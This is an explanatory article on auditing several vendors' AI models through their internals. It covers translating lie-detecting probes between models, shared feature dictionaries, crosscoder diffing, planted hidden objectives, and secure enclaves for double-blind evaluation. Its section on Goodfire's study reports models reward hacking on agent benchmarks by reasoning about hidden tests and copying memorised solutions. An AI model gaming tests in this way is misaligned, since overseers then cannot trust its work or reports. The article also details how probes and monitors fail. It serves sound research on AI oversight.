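An auditor who has built and calibrated a lie-detecting probe for one vendor's coding agent can't run it unchanged on a rival's. Researchers can now translate probes from one model to another, and translated probes often keep most of their accuracy. But they are better at recognising what a prompt contains than at predicting how a model will behave, and occasionally they fail completely. Every method also needs activations from the model under audit. The procedure for building a tool carries over best, so an auditor covering several vendors should expect to rebuild and recalibrate the tool for each one.

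### Why a finished tool doesn't carry over

The most obvious obstacle is that models differ in size. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six open models, including Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers and vectors of 3,840 numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. A probe built for Llama has 4,096 weights, so it can't score Gemma's shorter vectors. Layer numbers don't correspond either, since layer 20 is past the middle of Llama but not of Gemma.

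Models also split text into tokens differently. One might treat "unsafe" as a single token where another uses two, so the fifth token of a transcript can be a different piece of text in each. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends a window of tokens in each model until all the windows contain the same text, then compares the activations at the end of each window.

Models can also differ in architecture. Some use a mixture of experts. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) explains that this design replaces a layer's single network with several smaller ones, only a few of which process any given token. A probe can still read the vector that comes out of such a layer, but a tool that tracks individual neurons inside the layer is harder to apply, because many of those neurons don't run on a given token.

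Even if two models matched in all these respects, a probe for one would probably fail on the other, because training doesn't make models store a concept in the same direction. Take two toy models with d = 2. Model A represents a certain statement as h = (3, 1), and the probe w = (1, 0) reads off the first number:

w·h = 1×3 + 0×1 = 3

Model B holds exactly the same information, but rotated by 90 degrees, so it represents the statement as h′ = (−1, 3). The old probe now gives

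w·h′ = 1×(−1) + 0×3 = −1

With a threshold of 1, the auditor would flag the statement in Model A and clear it in Model B. To recover the score of 3, the auditor must also rotate the probe to w′ = (0, 1), but can't tell from h′ alone that this is needed.

Real models show the same failure. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width and number of layers, so a probe for one will run on the other without an error message. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, and the copied probes did no better than chance. An auditor would get normal-looking scores, with no error to signal that they were meaningless.

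### Translating a probe

The toy example also suggests a remedy. The auditor can give both models the same sentences, compare the resulting activations to work out the rotation, and apply it to the probe. Alpman and Altun did this with 600 ordinary, unlabeled sentences. They used a method called orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's.

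Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations for a fixed set of examples, called anchors, so they don't need to estimate a rotation. Suppose an anchor sentence has the activation (1, 1) in Model A and therefore (−1, 1) in Model B. The cosine of its angle to the statement is 4/√20, or about 0.89, in both models, because rotating all the activations together doesn't change the angles between them. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles whatever the model's size, and a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's.

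Both teams measure success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe that guesses at random gets 50%. They then calculate how much of the margin above 50% a probe keeps when transferred to another model. If a model's own probe scores 90% and a transferred one scores 80%, the transferred probe has kept 30 of 40 points, or 75%.

| What the probe predicts | Target model | Target's own probe | Transferred probe | Margin kept |
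|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is unsafe (Alpman and Altun) | Four Qwen and Gemma models | 97.6% | 97.0% | 99% |
| Whether a statement is true (Alpman and Altun) | Same four | 87.3% | 82.4% | 86% |
| Whether the model will switch its answer to agree with the user (Alpman and Altun) | Same four | 82% | 62% | 38% |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe, on one of two datasets (Bakker and Louizos) | Six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models | 94.9% | 86.4% | 81% |
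| Whether the model's maths solution will be correct (Bakker and Louizos) | Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma | 81.8% | 78.0% | 88% |
| The same | GPT-OSS-20B | About 78.5% | 52.4% | 8% |

These are good results for tools that never saw a labelled example from the target model. But AUROC overstates the performance of a probe that must raise few false alarms. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses when they allowed false alarms on only 10% of negative examples, and an auditor searching for rare lies would want a much lower rate.

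The table's third row is the most worrying for an auditor, whose claims are usually about behaviour. Whether a model gives in to a user's opinion depends on the model, whereas a request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe for any model. These models often gave in on different prompts, and their agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpman and Altun attribute the loss about equally to this disagreement and to the direction of the probe, which was fitted by logistic regression, transferring badly. A simpler probe, which takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes, fell less, from 78% to 71%. Disagreement between the models accounted for about a third of its loss over the full set of 300 prompts and nearly all of its loss on one subset.

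The failure on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B is worrying for a different reason. Probes for trivia questions transferred to it well, so an auditor who checked those first would have had good reason to trust the maths probe. The model's activations did contain the answer, since a maths probe trained on them worked well. GPT-OSS-20B was the only mixture-of-experts model in the maths test, which may or may not explain the failure.

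Auditors usually discover such a failure by testing the translated probe on labelled examples from the new model, but they could use those examples to train a new probe instead. Alpman and Altun estimate that a probe transferred from one source model was about as good as a new one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. They recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available, and transferring a probe only when the texts have been deleted or can't be shared. Most auditors assemble their own test transcripts, so they would usually do better to run these through each vendor's model and train a new probe for it.

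#### Steering and the quality of the map

Steering directions seem to lose more of their effectiveness than probes when translated between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Translated probes kept 81 to 91% of their margin above chance. Translated steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the twelve were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance. Within a single model, the best direction for detecting a concept was also not the best one for changing it. An auditor who wants to back up a probe with a causal test may therefore have to find a steering direction separately from the probe, and do so again for each model.

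*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a small network that learns to predict one model's activations from another's. Across 42 pairings of seven models, it reconstructed activations more accurately than every earlier method the researchers compared. However, Alpman and Altun found that accurate reconstruction can be a poor guide to whether probes will work. Each of the more flexible maps between models they tried matched activations on ordinary text more closely than a plain rotation did but transferred probes less well, even with 20,000 sentences to learn from.

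The proposed explanation is that activations on ordinary text vary mostly along a few strong directions. A flexible map reduces its error by reproducing those directions accurately and shrinking the others. The strongest quarter of directions held 97.3% of the variance, but about 40% of the weight of one maths probe lay in the other three quarters. A rotation preserves the probe's signal because it doesn't shrink any direction.

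### One tool for several models

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes and steering directions transferred between related models of different sizes, but sparse autoencoders did not transfer without extra training. Researchers have since tried training one dictionary of features on several models from the start.

Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary of features for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but training pushes each feature to respond to the same things in every model. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate dictionaries. Sharing would save an auditor a lot of work, because the features need to be named only once. An auditor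 can add a fifth model later by training only an encoder and decoder for it.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a more general version, a shared space that several tools can use. They trained it on four small models, then added OLMo-2-7B by fitting a pair of adapters that convert its activations into the shared space and back. Probes trained on the first four models worked unchanged on OLMo.

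Across the nine properties that Kim and colleagues tested, the probes' average AUROC was 95.9% on OLMo, compared with 96.6% on the original four models. The probes did worst on bias, scoring 85.3% on OLMo but at least 95% on each of the original models.

These figures cover only models that passed a screening test, but an auditor can't exclude a vendor whose model is incompatible. Before training, Kim and colleagues checked whether a simple map could match an activation from each candidate model to the right text out of 4,096. The map was right at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected.

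In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train a dictionary on a panel of four models and name its features. They then attach a fifth model and measure how much of its activations the dictionary can rebuild. To find what is unusual about the new model, they train a second dictionary on only the part the first could not rebuild. When they held out Qwen2.5-7B, the panel's dictionary left 73% of the variance in its activations unexplained, compared with 31 to 41% for the panel's own models. An auditor would therefore still have had to do most of the work of interpreting Qwen.

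### Whose activations a translation needs

All of these methods need activations from the model under audit, and most need another model's activations on the same text.

| Method | From the model under audit | From other models |
|---|---|---|
| Angles to anchors (Bakker and Louizos) | Angles to 300 or 600 anchors | A probe trained on a source model's angles |
| Rotation (Alpman and Altun) | Activations on 600 sentences | A source model's activations on the same sentences |
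| Shared space (Kim and colleagues) | Activations at about 10,000 points in a text | Activations from the four original models at the same points |
| Reference atlas (Wu and Che) | Activations on a body of ordinary text | Activations from the whole panel on the same text |

If the auditor developed the probe on an open model such as Llama, rival vendors wouldn't have to show each other anything. To translate the probe to each vendor's model, the auditor would ask the vendor for activations on the same 600 sentences. For one layer with vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 2.5 million numbers per vendor. The auditor would still need activations from the transcripts under audit, or a vendor willing to run the translated probe.

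With anchors, a vendor could release even less. It could compute the angles itself and give the auditor 300 numbers for each transcript, keeping the activations private. The auditor would then have to trust the vendor's calculation, unless secure hardware could verify it.

Comparing two closed models directly is much more demanding. The usual tool is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models' activations at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. If each activation were 4,096 numbers wide, each vendor would have to supply about 410 billion numbers, and someone would have to hold both sets. Two competitors seem unlikely to agree to this for anyone they didn't trust completely.

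### Standardising the tool, the recipe or the interface

People who call for standard auditing tools could mean a trained tool, the recipe for building it, or the software interface through which it reads activations. The trained tool is the least promising, for the reasons above, though it may keep working longer within one vendor's line of models. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model, and the unchanged monitor detected reward hacking in a later checkpoint. Bakker and Louizos moved a probe for multiple-choice questions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one, where it scored 94.8%, against 96.0% for the large model's own probe. A probe moved from the large model to the small one was close to useless.

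A recipe for a probe specifies the labelled examples, the layer and token to read, the kind of probe, and how to set the threshold. An auditor can follow it on any model that returns activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released finished verbalisers for popular open models, along with the code for training them. Someone auditing a closed model could use only the code.

In a study of reward hacking published in September 2026, Goodfire applied one method to large models from competing vendors. It tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Some models reasoned about hidden tests, and some copied a memorized solution word for word after being told to solve the problem themselves.

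Goodfire located an internal signal for this behaviour by subtracting the average activations on one group of simple, artificial coding examples from those on another. To check what the signal meant, the researchers looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well only on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Goodfire reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed.

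The artificial examples are the most useful ones for an auditor of several vendors because they don't depend on any one model having misbehaved. The auditor could run the same set through each vendor's model and compute a new direction from the results. Each direction would still need separate testing, because a signal that accompanies cheating in Kimi might be weaker or noisier in another vendor's model.

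#### Software for reading activations

The interface is the easiest of the three to standardise in principle, since it doesn't depend on what the activations mean. Researchers already have several, including NNsight and TransformerLens, which are flexible tools for reading and editing activations but can be slow on very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* estimates that collecting activations for 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens per second would take about a year of continuous computing. Vendors avoid such delays with serving software that spreads a model over many processors and handles many requests at once, but these optimisations also make activations harder to capture.

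Developers have started adding this ability to vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for probes, steering and activation oracles, ran 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives on a single processor in its developers' tests, though they expected a planned version of NNsight to close the gap. The plugin is less flexible, so a user who wants an unusual kind of measurement has to edit its code. vLLM itself can now also save activations from chosen layers to a file, according to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*. The saved activations are enough for a probe but not for steering.

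*OrigaMI* (2026) explains why a common interface for steering would need more detail. Some methods read one layer, test the result, and then change a later layer during the same pass, so the serving software has to keep every read and write in the right order and place. A shared format may be enough for probes. *Undercurrent* (2026) lets users define a probe in a short configuration file, which an auditor could in principle send to every vendor, changing the layer and weights for each model.

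All of this software works on models the user can already run. A closed vendor would have to build an equivalent into its own systems and agree with the auditor on details that are easy to overlook. Alpman and Altun read the last token of each prompt at 60% of the model's depth, used each model's own chat format, turned off written reasoning, and fixed the date in the prompts for Llama and OLMo. If one vendor's interface added today's date and another's didn't, the activations would differ for a reason unrelated to safety.

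### Audits where permission is no obstacle

Anyone can download and examine an open-weight model, so these models show what remains difficult once an auditor has access. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared open-weight models from competing companies. Bricken works at Anthropic and Jiralerspong was a fellow there, so this wasn't an independent audit, but they didn't need the other companies' cooperation.

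The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. An ordinary crosscoder tends to find features that both models share, because those help reconstruct both sets of activations. So the researchers reserved some features for each model and blocked them from contributing to the other's reconstruction. They then had a language model describe the features, and tested the features by steering.

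No one specified in advance which features the method should find. In Qwen, it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering this feature turned censorship on politically sensitive topics up or down. In Llama, it found a feature for American exceptionalism, which made the model assert American superiority. In GPT-OSS, it found a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and steering could switch the refusals on and off. The ordinary crosscoder found only one, less distinct version of the Chinese feature and missed the American one.

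This is the strongest demonstration so far that one method can examine several vendors' models and find differences that matter to users. Its main limitation as an audit is that it looks for differences, so if both models lied to users in the same way, the relevant feature would probably end up among the shared ones, which nobody would be examining. In tests on artificial data, the modified crosscoder also usually raised more false alarms than the ordinary one, which the researchers consider an acceptable tradeoff for missing fewer differences.

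Wu and Che's findings about Qwen2.5 are also relative to other models. Their leftover dictionary contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Steering along these features changed how often Qwen refused political requests and how often it framed issues in terms of law and order, but had no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che limit this finding to a comparison with Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo on the prompts they used. Had they compared Qwen with other Chinese models, the same features might not have stood out.

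Governments audit open models as well. In July 2026 the British and American AI institutes assessed Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes the model's results on ExploitBench, which measures how often a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Behavioural tests like this one directly measure what a model can do, and their results are easy to compare across vendors.

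Larger models are also harder to audit, even when their weights are open. Most research on transfer used models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, which fit on a single processor. Goodfire has shown that outsiders can build probes for much larger models, but few auditors have its engineering staff. An audit of downloaded weights may also miss the filters and system prompts in the vendor's own product.

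### Whether two vendors' scores can be compared

The scale of raw probe scores can differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary within a class of similar texts and found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Scores along a typical direction would therefore be several hundred times more spread out in Gemma, even if both models represented the concept equally clearly.

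Setting each probe's threshold to give the same false alarm rate solves this, provided the auditor uses the right kind of honest examples. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms using harmless prompts from one dataset, then applied it to safe prompts from another dataset that were written to sound dangerous. False alarms rose to 31% for transferred probes and 27% for the models' own probes. When they set the threshold using safe prompts from the second dataset, the rate returned to about 5%.

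At that rate, the probes based on a difference of averages caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts after transfer, while probes fitted by logistic regression caught 50.7% on the same models and prompts. If an auditor used one kind of probe for one vendor and the other kind for its competitor, the gap could look like a difference between the vendors.

Equal false-alarm rates still aren't enough for a fair comparison. Suppose two vendors' agents each lie in 1% of transcripts, and both probes wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. The first probe catches 90% of lies and the second catches 40%. The auditor would flag

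0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.89%

of the first agent's transcripts, and

0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.39%

of the second's. The second agent would look more honest only because its probe is worse. An auditor who knew both catch rates could correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of transcripts flagged, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Both agents would come out at 1%.

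#### Shared tests with planted flaws

An auditor could compare catch rates across vendors by planting the same flaws in a copy of each vendor's model. Wu and Che did this on a small scale, giving Mistral and Qwen the same three hidden objectives, including promoting a made-up dessert brand and defending Ptolemy's theory of the planets. In all six runs they scored, three for each model, their method ranked the planted feature first in the leftover dictionary. On Mistral, neither a sparse autoencoder trained for that model nor a crosscoder comparing it with one other model did so. However, these objectives are so odd that they should be easier to isolate than a realistic tendency to misreport test results.

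Doing this across closed vendors would require more access than an audit that uses only probes, because each vendor would have to let the auditor fine-tune a copy of its model as well as read the activations. It would also be a lot of work. AuditBench used 56 altered versions of a single Llama model, and the same set for one model from each of three vendors would come to 168.

The same training examples may not produce equally strong flaws in every model. One model might start lying in half of its reports and another in a tenth, and a probe could then do better on the first only because its lies were more blatant. The auditor would have to measure each altered model's behaviour and adjust the training until the rates were similar. The labels would also have to come from what each model did, since the models in Alpman and Altun's sycophancy test gave in on very different prompts.

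Each vendor's set would also need control copies, trained for just as long on harmless material, so that the auditor could tell whether a probe was detecting the flaw or only the fine-tuning. Mixing a lot of unrelated conversation into the training data would help with this, as it did for the secret-keeping models.

The auditor would want to keep some of the planted flaws secret from the vendors, but this is harder to arrange because a vendor could see the training examples if the fine-tuning took place on its own machines. The auditor could develop and publish one set of flaws on open models, where anyone can check the method, and save a private set for closed models.

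## Giving access to internals without giving away the model

An auditor could keep its planted flaws secret from the vendor by fine-tuning the model on its own machines, but it would then hold the weights, which an intruder could steal. The same dilemma comes up whenever an auditor wants to read a closed model's activations.

Secure enclaves can now remove much of this risk. In August 2026 Google announced that outside organisations had tested one of its proprietary models in an enclave, without Google seeing the tests or the testers seeing the weights. But that pilot released only text. The main published test of reading activations in an enclave used an open model, and the system for deciding what may leave the enclave is still mostly a design.

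### What each side has to protect

The weights are a vendor's most valuable secret, but the vendor also wants to protect the architecture and the code that runs the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) add in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be sensitive. Both write for Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves.

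Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks in outside access, including theft. An outsider might also reconstruct the model's capabilities, tamper with the model or get around its safeguards. Someone could expose material by accident or steal an evaluator's login details, and access might continue after the audit ends. An enclave protects best against theft and much less against risks such as stolen login details. Google supported their project, and 39 experts contributed, some from vendors.

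The auditor needs to protect its test prompts and the code that scores the replies. Prompts that a vendor sees can end up in the training data, even unintentionally. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. In an activation-level audit, the auditor would also want to hide its probes and the labelled examples used to build them.

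### Three ways to arrange access

The auditor can work on the vendor's premises or use an interface that the vendor runs, or both sides can send their secrets to an enclave.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site work but considered it unfeasible at the time. Vendors have since let a few evaluators in, but too few to cover every model. On-site evaluators can follow up a surprising result immediately and ask staff about it. But the vendor has to trust them with what they see, and they have to run their tests on machines the vendor controls.

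A vendor-run interface takes requests from outside and returns activations or steered replies. Researchers already have something similar for open models. *eDIF* (2025) describes a plan for a European version of NDIF, a service that lets research groups run interpretability experiments remotely on shared processors with the models already loaded. The steerable endpoint that Apollo Research wants would be such an interface for a closed model. A vendor-run interface is probably the easiest arrangement for a vendor to set up, but the auditor has to trust the readings. If the vendor of the coding agent returned activations from an older and more honest version, the auditor would have no direct way to tell.

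| Arrangement | What the vendor has to trust | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work | The auditor's staff, and its own controls on what they can copy | The vendor's machines, and the vendor's promise not to record the tests |
| Vendor-run interface | The limits on what the interface returns | The vendor's promise to run the right model, return true readings and not keep the tests |
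| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the host of the machine, the agreed software and the limits on what leaves | The same, and the vendor's word that it loaded the right weights, unless someone checks them |

The two sides could also use a neutral organisation's computers, an option that *TRUCE* (2024) compares with enclaves. Both would then have to trust that organisation with everything. They need to trust an enclave's host less, because the enclave greatly reduces what the host can see.

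### How an enclave works

Whoever runs an ordinary computer can read what is in its memory, and can also run a different program from the one they promised. An enclave is meant to prevent the first and expose the second. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private key from them, and the chip maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
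2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The host sees only scrambled data, and the key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
4. The chip signs a report of these hashes, which is the attestation. The vendor and the auditor each request a report containing a random number of their own, so that nobody can pass off an old one. They compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on.
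5. If everything matches, each side opens an encrypted connection directly to the enclave. The vendor uploads its weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor uploads its tests and scoring code.
6. Both sides review the code and approve it. The enclave doesn't run anything that only one of them has approved.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side the two agreed should have it. Then it shuts down.

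In step 4, a matching hash shows only that the enclave is running a particular file. To know what that file does, the auditor or someone it trusts has to rebuild it from public source code and get the same hash.

Each side's code may itself be secret, which is a problem for step 6. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. Running a language model mostly involves mathematical operations from public libraries such as PyTorch, and an operation like adding two lists of numbers can't send a prompt over the internet. The auditor can therefore confirm, without learning how the model works, that the hidden code has no way to leak the tests.

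#### How far the hardware can be trusted

Trask and colleagues say the host and the chip maker would have to collude to break the arrangement, and they don't call it trustless. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, is more cautious. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes the technology as a significant extra layer of defence that still has vulnerabilities, lacks security certifications, and isn't enough on its own to secure a whole system.

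Enclaves can be vulnerable to physical attacks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that chip makers have favoured designs that barely slow AI workloads, even when this makes them less resistant to someone with physical access to the machine. An enclave also encrypts the contents of memory but doesn't hide which parts a program accesses. On Intel's TDX, a widely available enclave technology, a malicious host can use that pattern to work out what users typed. Nor does an enclave protect copies of the weights that the vendor keeps elsewhere, such as in backups.

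### The double-blind test of Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In place of a secret model and secret questions, they used GPT-2, a small, old open model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each side could approve or refuse every computation, and that the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave.

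The 2026 pilot was the first with real secrets on both sides, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, which ran on a single H100 graphics processor in Google's own cloud. AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test, using its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

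The pilot released the model's replies as text, but no activations. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies themselves, whereas in the general design the enclave sends the evaluator aggregate results. Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In the terms of this reference, AVERI had black-box access with unusually good protection for its tests.

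Trask and colleagues give no scores, so their report is evidence that the procedure can work, not that Gemini is safe. They put the slowdown from encryption below 5%, but they take that figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the processor, and don't report measuring it in the pilot. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives similar figures, under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. Until mid-2026, there was much less evidence for models spread across several processors. Tinfoil (2026) looked for public measurements of this kind on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and found only one paper, which used emulated drivers.

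#### What AVERI still had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design. Gemini's code uses some of Google's own functions as well as public ones, and rewriting it to remove Google's functions would have been too much work. AVERI accepted that it therefore couldn't inspect all the code or have the software check the hidden parts against the approved list.

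The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get an identical file, because each build includes private signing keys. The pilot also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

These gaps matter more because Google was both the vendor and the cloud company, and the guarantee depends on the cloud company having no reason to work against the user. Google kept the machines in its own buildings, wrote the code that AVERI couldn't see, and checked the attestation. None of this suggests that Google cheated. The pilot's main purpose was to keep prompts from leaking by accident into training data, and it gives good protection against that. An auditor who suspected the vendor of dishonesty would have less reason to rely on it.

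An audit covering several vendors would ideally use a host that doesn't sell models of its own, though that rules out several of the largest cloud companies. It would also need more memory than the 80 gigabytes on a single H100. Trask and colleagues say frontier models, which are growing past trillions of parameters, will need clusters of processors with encrypted links between them.

They also say computation is no longer the main bottleneck. Most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and reviewing each other's code, and an auditor would have to repeat much of that with every vendor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

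### Reading activations inside an enclave

An ordinary enclave makes it hard to study a model's internals. According to a paper on confidential inference from Anthropic, debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces don't work inside one, so nobody can watch or alter a program as it runs. Enclaves are meant to prevent this kind of access, but an auditor needs something close to it to use a probe or a steering direction. The tools for reading activations therefore have to be part of the software that both sides approve in advance.

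*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a three-part design for doing this. An enclave holds the model, a standard interface lets the auditor obtain "analytical signals" from it without seeing the raw parameters, and a controlled exit limits how much information can leave. The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, in the hope that more vendors will accept one. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but somebody still has to build and test the interface.

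Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of this on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. Alejandro Tlaie Boria led the work, which used vLLM-Lens, the plugin for reading and steering activations. The model ran in an enclave spanning eight H200 processors on Tinfoil's platform. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that encryption slowed the model by 33 to 38% with the plugin attached and by about 5 to 7% in ordinary use.

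#### Why activations cost more

Most of the extra delay comes from the way the plugin makes the model run. A language model does nearly all its computing on graphics processors (GPUs), but a general-purpose processor, the CPU, sends them instructions. Each token takes hundreds of operations. Instead of sending a separate instruction for each operation, vLLM records the sequence of operations once and then replays it with a single instruction per token.

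vLLM-Lens can't use these recordings. It attaches small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and a replay skips that code. So the plugin turns the recordings off, and the CPU goes back to issuing instructions one at a time. Encryption barely affects computing inside the GPU, but it slows every exchange between the CPU and the GPU, and there are now far more of them.

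McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the two causes by timing the same work in three ways:

| How the model ran | Encryption off | Encryption on | Slowdown from encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with recordings | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| vLLM without recordings | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| vLLM without recordings, with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Turning off the recordings accounts for nearly all the jump, since adding the plugin raises the slowdown by only about five points. The times appear to come from a different model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma list GLM-5.1's slowdowns separately, as 6.7% with recordings and 33.4% with the plugin. The 38% at the top of their range therefore probably doesn't apply to GLM-5.1.

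The percentages also leave out the largest slowdown, which comes from recording activations. Even with encryption off, the model takes about 3.6 times as long with recording as without it. Going from ordinary use to reading activations in an enclave increases the time from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, or nearly five times as long. An auditor who used the same plugin on the vendor's premises without an enclave would still face most of that slowdown.

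Some of this should be fixable. vLLM can keep the recordings for most layers and turn them off only where the plugin is reading, which would suit a probe that needs a single layer. McCann-Sayles and Verma leave this for future work. Meanwhile, auditors should be careful which figure they plan around. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for a November event in Brussels, advertises 5 to 7% extra time on a model with 744 billion parameters, but that figure matches ordinary use of GLM-5.1, not the reading of its activations.

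The test also covered only some of the access Pour Demain proposes for auditors, which includes steering, gradients, and an analysis of which small networks a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. *vLLM-Lens* works only with the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so the last two would need other software. And since anyone can download GLM-5.1, there were no secret weights to protect. The test is good evidence about cost and feasibility, but it couldn't show what a vendor would allow to leave the enclave.

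### What can safely leave the enclave

An enclave keeps the weights in, but it also has to let something out, and activations are very large. Take a model with 80 layers and 8,192 values per layer, stored at 2 bytes each. For every token, it produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes. A million tokens, which is a thousand fairly short transcripts, would come to 1.3 terabytes. If the enclave ran a probe and released one 4-byte score per token, the total would be 4 megabytes.

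This difference matters to vendors because malicious code that got past the review could use the connection to steal the model. A model of that shape might have 70 billion parameters and take up 140 gigabytes, so a connection that can carry 1.3 terabytes of activations could carry out the whole model nine times. A strict limit of 4 megabytes would protect the vendor even if the code review failed, because the attacker could take only about 0.003% of the model.

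Activations depend on the model's parameters, so someone who collects enough of them may be able to infer some of those parameters or train an imitation. A probe score reveals much less, but the vendor would still want to limit how many scores an auditor can collect.

The sizes for other outputs fall between the two. These figures assume the same model and a million tokens of transcripts:

| What leaves | Approximate size |
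|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 terabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 16 gigabytes |
| 50 sparse autoencoder features per token, at 8 bytes each | 400 megabytes |
| A verbaliser's description of one token in every hundred, at 2,000 bytes each | 20 megabytes |
| One probe score per token | 4 megabytes |
| One probe score per 1,000-token transcript | 4 kilobytes |

An auditor who analyses activations inside the enclave can get most of their benefit without exporting them. To build a probe, the auditor would upload labelled transcripts, fit and calibrate the probe there, and export only the error rates and scores. The auditor would compare layers the same way.

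An enclave would help most with verbalisers, because an auditor could train one inside it without holding the weights or relying on the vendor to do the training. But this training would need far more hardware than the single H100 in the Gemini pilot.

The drawback is that the auditor has to know in advance what to ask for. In the auditing games, auditors often made progress by noticing something odd and following it up with a new experiment. If both sides had to approve every new piece of code, each follow-up could take days. As a compromise, they could approve kinds of computation in advance, such as "fit a linear probe at any layer and return its scores", and cap the total data released. The auditor could then explore freely within those limits. Releasing less data also makes a finding harder to check, because a second auditor who doubted a score would have no activations to examine.

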